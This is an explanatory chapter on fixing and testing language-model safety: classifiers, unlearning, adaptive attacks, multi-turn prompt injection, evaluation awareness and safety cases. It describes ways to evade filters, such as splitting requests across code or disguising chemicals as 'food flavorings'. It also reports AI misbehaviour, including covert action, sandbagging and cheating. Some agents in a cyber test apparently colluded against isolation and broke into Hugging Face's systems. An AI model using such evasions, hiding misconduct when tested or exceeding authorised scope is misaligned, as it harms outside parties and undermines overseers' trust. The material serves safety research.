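On average, ReSI removed about 97% of the failures on the familiar kind of request and about 63% of those under X-Teaming, so the models must have learned more than the surface features of the training attacks. The gap may mean that they also learned some of those features, but X-Teaming is a stronger attack and would probably leave more failures anyway.

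The familiar test can be misleading. A simpler repair method, A3, reduced Ministral's failures on WildJailbreak from 85.2% to 20.4%, but the repaired model still failed 95.6% of the time under X-Teaming.

All four models ended up more resistant to X-Teaming than the commercial models in the comparison. The best of the commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna, failed 56.7% of the time. But resistance to one attack is a narrow basis for comparing whole products. After retraining, Qwen and DeepSeek answered slightly more harmless requests, while Ministral and Safin answered 2.8 percentage points fewer. Ministral also lost about five points on a test of graduate-level science. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

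The loop accepted one to three rounds of repair for each model. It stopped because no further candidate improved safety on the loop's validation questions without unacceptable side effects, and those questions came from the familiar kind of request. Safin stopped after one round with almost no failures left on WildJailbreak, but X-Teaming still succeeded against it 43.4% of the time.

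## Filters, data removal and unlearning

Most retraining needs examples of failures, and the repaired model may still fail in ways the examples did not cover. A developer can also put a filter around the model, keep dangerous material out of its training data, or suppress a capability after training. None of these methods requires predicting which attacks people will try.

### Constitutional classifiers

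A filter reads what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks some of it. The lamp shop considered a simple one, a refund tool that rejects any payment without a log entry. Judging whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon is harder and usually requires another language model.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained two such models, one to judge requests and one to judge replies:

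1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. One version blocks advice on obtaining restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry.
2. A model without safety training writes requests and answers of each kind.
3. Software translates and rephrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, while another model writes new attacks.
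4. The researchers fine-tune the two classifiers on the results, along with ordinary harmless text.

After each token of a reply, the output classifier estimates whether the full reply will be harmful, so it can stop the model mid-sentence.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one strategy that drew detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with a single strategy, even when the answers only had to be half as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, the prototype they were attacking would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to use.

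Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless content. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks seeking information on chemical weapons from 86% to less than 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were aimed at the prototype, not this version.

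*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a request across pieces of code and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its reply, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", which a filter that saw only the reply might miss. Such tricks tend to make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%, but attackers might find others that reduce the model's capability less.

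The researchers therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the request. To save compute, they later added a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations and needs almost no compute itself. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the larger classifier. The final decision combines both scores. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it does not block any exchange by itself.

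| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Added computing, compared with the earlier design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Attackers found only one serious jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system, and nobody found one that got answers to all eight questions.

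The saving in computing is large and easy to measure, but the gain in security is less certain. Even if all the attempts were independent, one success in 198,000 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the earlier design's measured rate of 0.019 per thousand. The systems also guarded different models, and the bounty rules changed. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured the earlier design's rate at only 0.073%, which makes the improvement smaller.

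### Rapid response

A company can retrain a filter much faster than it can retrain the model behind it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that some attacks will succeed and that the company will notice them afterwards. Suppose the lamp shop finds from its records that the regional-manager story has worked. A language model could summarise the trick and write hundreds of messages that use it in other ways, and the shop could then train its filter on these and on ordinary customer messages.

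The researchers tried this with six kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two small models, generating 1,000 imitations of each kind. Retraining the filter on one real example of each kind, plus the imitations, cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. The success rate of altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the filter had trained on other codes, fell by a factor of more than 15. Across both sets of tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the real examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it also trained on all the imitations. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

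The researchers prepared the altered versions in advance, so no attacker could study the new filter and adapt to it. The first attacker also gets an answer before the company can react. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response is a poor defence where one answer could cause great harm. It suits misuse that takes many conversations, such as a long campaign of fraud.

### Removing the data

Removing documents from the training data can prevent a model from learning the dangerous facts in them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with documents on subjects related to biological weapons and some without. They used fairly harmless knowledge of virology and laboratory methods as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

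Their filter had two stages. The first let through any document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which was over 90% of documents. A small classifier then checked the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

Ignorance was hard to measure, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a second test in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

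The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the computing needed is still not a huge obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to collect good training text. The test and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

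The filtered models could still use information they were given, and they answered questions about a relevant scientific paper well when the prompt included its summary. An agent with web search could therefore find much of what the filter removed, although a person with the same search tool could find it too. This limit can be useful to a company that runs its own model, because the company could give trusted biologists access to a database that other users cannot reach.

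The main drawback of filtering is that developers have to choose what to remove before an expensive training run, and cannot use filtering to repair a finished model. Removing whole documents also loses harmless material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as their test subject. This preserved more of the knowledge they wanted to keep. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and for the largest, learning medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how to steer unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training so that developers can remove it later.

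### Circuit breakers and unlearning

Unlearning tries to take knowledge or a capability out of a model that already has it. A simple method trains the model to do worse on the unwanted text and to keep doing well on other text. Circuit breakers, a related technique, alter the model's activations when it starts to produce something harmful. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tune a copy of the model to minimise

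$$c_1\,\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(a(x_h),\,a'(x_h))\big)\;+\;c_2\,\|a(x_b)-a'(x_b)\|$$

Here $a$ is the original model's activations and $a'$ is the copy's. $x_h$ is a harmful text and $x_b$ is a harmless one. The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the original activations on a harmful text are (3, 4), changing them to (4, −3) brings the first term down to zero. ReLU removes any reward for turning them past a right angle. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

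The harmful texts are mostly answers, so the method does not have to anticipate how an attacker will ask. On Llama 3 8B, the method lowered the average attack success rate across ten tests from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on standard benchmarks. But later that year, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to one of the attacks, which alters the embeddings of the input. The changed attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 9.6% for that kind of attack in the original test on Llama 3. Such an attack requires access to the model's internals.

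Fine-tuning is an even simpler attack. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used it to test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn the years of hundreds of historical events, then retrained it on 628 of these facts and asked about 157 others. The year of one event gives almost no information about the year of another, so retraining could not have taught the model the other answers. Across several methods and subjects, retraining brought accuracy on the questions left out of it back to at least 88% of the original model's. Multiple-choice questions allow some lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

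*Erase or Hide?* (2025) offers the explanation that some neurons learn to suppress the knowledge while the neurons that hold it stay largely intact. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* reports that 16 steps of fine-tuning, with at most 128 examples, reliably undid the leading unlearning methods. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) recovered almost all of the lost performance even when they trained on unrelated data. They also found that unlearning had noticeably damaged the models' general abilities.

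Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all the biology knowledge came back after 200 steps. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (September 2026) claims much better resistance with little loss of usefulness, but the circuit breakers showed that such claims need independent testing.

### Who can rely on which repair

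A company that runs a model on its own servers can put a filter between the model and every user, and update it whenever a new attack appears. It can also make some use of fragile unlearning. If customers fine-tune the model through the company's service, the company still holds the weights and can reapply the unlearning with little compute, as the Gauss-Newton paper suggests.

A publisher of open weights has neither option, because anyone can download the model and run it without the filter. In research priorities written after the Singapore meeting, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that careful selection of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model. This fits the gap between 16 steps and 10,000, although the two experiments used different models and attacks.

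An alignment researcher may object that a filter leaves the model's disposition unchanged. A model willing to explain how to make a nerve agent is just as willing when a classifier deletes the explanation. Zou and colleagues similarly distinguish reducing a model's exposure to attacks from removing its ability to produce harmful output. Data removal does not fully answer the objection either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harm. In other researchers' experiments, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak.

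The usual reply is that no single repair has to be perfect, because several layers together lower the total risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$, and the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets through all of them is

$$m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_n$$

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 0.1% if they failed independently. But if the second layer misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, and the third misses 80% of those that get past both, the total is $0.1\times0.6\times0.8=4.8\%$, or 48 times as many. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares seven alignment techniques, points out that layers with exactly the same weaknesses would give no extra protection.

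There is some evidence that real layers of filters fail on different prompts. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red team's prompts, 14% worked against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%, so the second filter caught about three-quarters of what the first had missed. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. Still, all these filters learned from examples based on a constitution, so a danger that its writers overlooked could get past all of them.

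An attacker can also defeat defences one at a time. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breakers to their filtered models, which made the models much worse at using dangerous information in the prompt. But when attackers fine-tuned the models first and then put the information in the prompt, none of the combinations of defences stopped the attack.

For the alignment researcher, the model itself may be the common cause when several safeguards fail. If its aims are harmful, its refusal training and its willingness to report problems may fail together, leaving only the safeguards that do not depend on its cooperation. A filter is one of these, but a filter trained to detect content about chemical weapons would probably not detect a model quietly sabotaging software.

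## What a clean test result shows

After a repair, a developer tests the model again and hopes to find no failures. If the test comes back clean, people may describe the model as safe, but they could mean any of these claims:

- Nobody found a failure in a particular search.
- Failures are rare among inputs of a particular kind.
- Failures are impossible within a particular set of inputs.

Suppose the lamp shop's repaired model pays no undeserved refunds in 300 test conversations. If the shop drew these at random from real customers' conversations, the $3/n$ rule gives 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than 1% of such conversations. If the testers made up all 300, the shop knows only that the testers found no failure. In either case, only a proof could show that failures are impossible.

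### Designing the re-test

A re-test needs held-out attacks, but these stop being held out once the developer acts on the results. If the lamp shop adjusts its model after each re-test with the same attacks, it gradually fits the model to them. It should use one set of attacks to choose between repairs and save another for a single final test.

Real attackers also respond to repairs, so the re-test should include an adaptive attack. The lamp shop should tell its testers exactly what it changed and let them plan new stories around the change.

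To check whether the repair made the model less useful, the shop should put the same honest requests to the old and new models. The repaired model refused 6 of 100 customers who had returned their lamps. That is a serious loss of usefulness if the old model refused none of them, but no loss if it refused the same six.

The testers should also state how many attempts they made, how much time and computing they used, and what they knew about the defence. A clean result from 200 attempts by people unfamiliar with the system is much weaker evidence than one from 200,000 attempts by experts who had read the code.

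Small tests often can't show whether a repair worked. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a repair that cuts a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect it only 22.6% of the time.

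### Adaptive attacks on 12 defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider puts instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

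The researchers used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and a public contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand. Four of the defences had these results:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate in earlier or fixed tests | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
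| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt the activations behind harmful answers | 3.8% on average | 100% |

The circuit breakers' 3.8% comes from their designers' own tests, which used a different mix of attacks.

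Four other defences were filters that try to detect attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice and compares its actions. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with a full description of it. A re-test that keeps the defence secret from its attackers can therefore make the defence look better than it is.

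On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants every time. This comparison favours the humans because it pools the successes of hundreds of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, rather than how much computing an attack would need. Their percentages therefore don't show how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed, and they accept that filters still stop unsophisticated attacks. But the results are strong evidence against trusting a low score on a fixed list of attacks. They think a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

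### Single messages and whole conversations

Many safety tests send one message and judge one reply. In May 2026, the networking company Cisco compared this approach with longer conversations on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the company used 30,090 single messages and 1,456 conversations. These are some of the attack success rates:

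| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The models' ranking changed with the type of test. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, at about 8%. Results also depended on a model's settings. When the testers turned on Grok's reasoning mode, its attack success rate in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%.

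The conversation figures are imprecise. If Cisco divided its conversations evenly, each model had about 97, so a rate of 16.2% has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Gemini 3 Pro is too large to be. The two tests also used different kinds of attack, so the number of messages may not fully explain the difference between their results.

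Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in concluding that companies need protection outside the model. It also tested models without the filters that companies usually add. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Cisco's head of AI threat research said that such filters reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

*Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), from Anthropic, which sells models, points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. Business Standard describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic therefore has a second model play the user and fails the model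 being tested if any of its replies in the conversation is inappropriate.

Anthropic also criticises scoring safety by how often a model refuses. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score but give no help to people who needed it. Anthropic wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers, and to check AI judges against human experts. An AI judge may pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning, or favour models from its own company. Ryan writes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that even the order of the options in a multiple-choice test can change a result.

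### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness complicated an encouraging result in alignment research, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. Covert action includes lying to users, secretly sabotaging work and deliberately underperforming on tests.

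On 26 kinds of held-out test that were unlike the training, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. A good repair should pass tests like these. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert action became less common if the model believed it was being tested and more common if it did not. They could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

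A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Let $a$ be the share of test cases that a model recognises as tests. Its measured rate of covert action is

$$a\,c_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,c_{\text{real}}$$

where $c_{\text{test}}$ is its rate when it recognises the test and $c_{\text{real}}$ is its rate when it believes the situation is real. Suppose it never acts covertly in a recognised test, but does so 10% of the time otherwise. If training raises $a$ from 20% to 90%, the measured rate falls from 8% to 1%, although the model's behaviour in real use has not changed at all.

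Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six OpenAI models respect warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did better in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

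The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because they took the warning for a planted instruction. Hsu and Arnesen found that simply telling the models they were in a test did not significantly change their behaviour, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

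The test was still useful for comparing models, since those that scored better also tended to do better in real use. But the sample was small, and the researchers could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

Another model did change its behaviour when told about a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment with a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

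Rates of cheating also depend heavily on which tasks are used. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on a benchmark that the same author is helping to develop. It cheated 4.1% of the time in 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, according to the news site Fakti.bg.

Developers have tried to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes a test in which a new model continues real conversations while another model simulates the tools. Small inconsistencies in the simulated results can still reveal the test, and newer models are better at detecting them. OpenAI also monitors its models during real work, where there is no test to recognise, but monitors can miss bad behaviour and rare failures may take a long time to appear.

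### How much evidence a clean result provides

Even if a model cannot recognise a test, a clean result may mean little. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, calculates how far it should change a tester's mind. Suppose a model's failure rate is either $p$ or half of $p$. The chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$ at the higher rate and $(1-p/2)^n$ at the lower one. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

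$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. If $p$ is 1%, a clean run of AdvBench's 520 prompts gives a ratio of about 0.07, which shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 14. If $p$ is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the odds shift by a factor of only 1.3.

| Higher failure rate ($p$) | Clean tests needed to shift the odds tenfold | To shift them a hundredfold |
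|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Such sets can provide good evidence about common failures, but not about the rare, catastrophic ones that worry alignment researchers most. They provide even less evidence if many prompts are variations on the same idea. In one of Kaur's examples, if prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, AdvBench's 520 prompts would provide only as much evidence as about 153 independent ones.

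Kaur defends benchmarks against critics who consider them almost worthless, and argues that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. At a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both results favour the safer model, because we would expect about five failures at the 1% rate.

The same reasoning applies to skilled attackers. Suppose a red team's campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine, because the campaign fails on 90% of acceptable models and 10% of unsafe ones. If the campaign would instead break 85% of acceptable models, a failure raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

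An attack success rate gives at most one of these two numbers, how often a campaign breaks unsafe models or how often it breaks acceptable ones. Testers can learn the first by trying the campaign on models with planted flaws, like those in the auditing games. The second is much harder to learn. The attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* got past all 12 defences, so nobody knows how they would fare against a good one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety.

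When an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, testers must count them as one campaign rather than a hundred independent tests. A campaign that exposes deliberately planted flaws may work less well on a model that hides its bad behaviour when its input looks like a test.

Like the $3/n$ rule, these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble real use. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled ordinary messages to chatbots. That comparison is little evidence of whether the prompts resemble real attacks, and no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

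Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, are more worried about this assumption than about sample size. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict what happens in real use, and warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The report's forerunner, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), had already noted that red teams missed various faults in general-purpose models, and that some harms arise only once many people use a system.

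More tests would not close this gap, because they would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely. Kaur accepts that a good test needs realistic inputs as well as enough of them. The sample sizes in the table are therefore the minimum needed to support the claim, and even a larger test needs separate evidence that the model behaves the same way in real use.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence can include much more than test results. The lamp shop might claim that undeserved refunds will cost it less than £500 a month. It could support this by showing that the refund tool rejects payments without a log entry, that warehouse staff rarely log a return by mistake, and that a manager approves every refund above £200. Clean test results for the model would be only a small part of the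 argument, and the shop would not need to show that the model never falls for a lie.

Safety claims about dangerous capabilities in frontier models often have to rely more on test results. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that safety cases built on such tests depend on many assumptions, which developers should state and defend. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies publish results, some of which look worryingly strong, usually without explaining why those results indicate safety. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biologist and policy researcher Steph Batalis recommends asking of any safety test what the researchers measured and which claims that supports.

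Different kinds of evidence add less to each other if they share a weakness. A company might have clean results from a benchmark, a red team and an automated auditor. If the model recognised all three as tests and behaved well for that reason, the three results may be worth little more than one. Kaur also makes this point, but has not worked out how to combine different kinds of evidence, which is the main purpose of a safety case. The calculations are therefore useful for checking one part of a safety case, but they can't replace the whole case.

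Outsiders can also challenge the argument. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies should try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments. With such access, evaluators could learn how many versions of a test a company ran before it reported a clean result.

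### Two tests with consequences

A failed test can be enough to change a decision. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that its users had authorised. The tests had shown that the model could overstep, so OpenAI did not need to know exactly how often this would happen in real use. Clean results would have left the company with all the questions above about how hard it had looked and whether the model had recognised the tests.

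Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. The test had therefore harmed an outside company, and any scores from it would be hard to interpret, because many of the agents were studying the scoring rather than simply doing their tasks.

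Some tests are riskier than ordinary use because developers switch off safeguards to see how a model behaves without them. Anthropic has also had incidents. According to Ryan, it temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still needed that access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that it also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

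Precautions that protect outsiders during a test can make the test less informative. An agent with no internet access cannot attack a real company, but it may notice that the websites around it are fake and act differently as a result. A developer testing a dangerous model therefore has to accept either some risk to outsiders or weaker evidence about what the model would do in real use.
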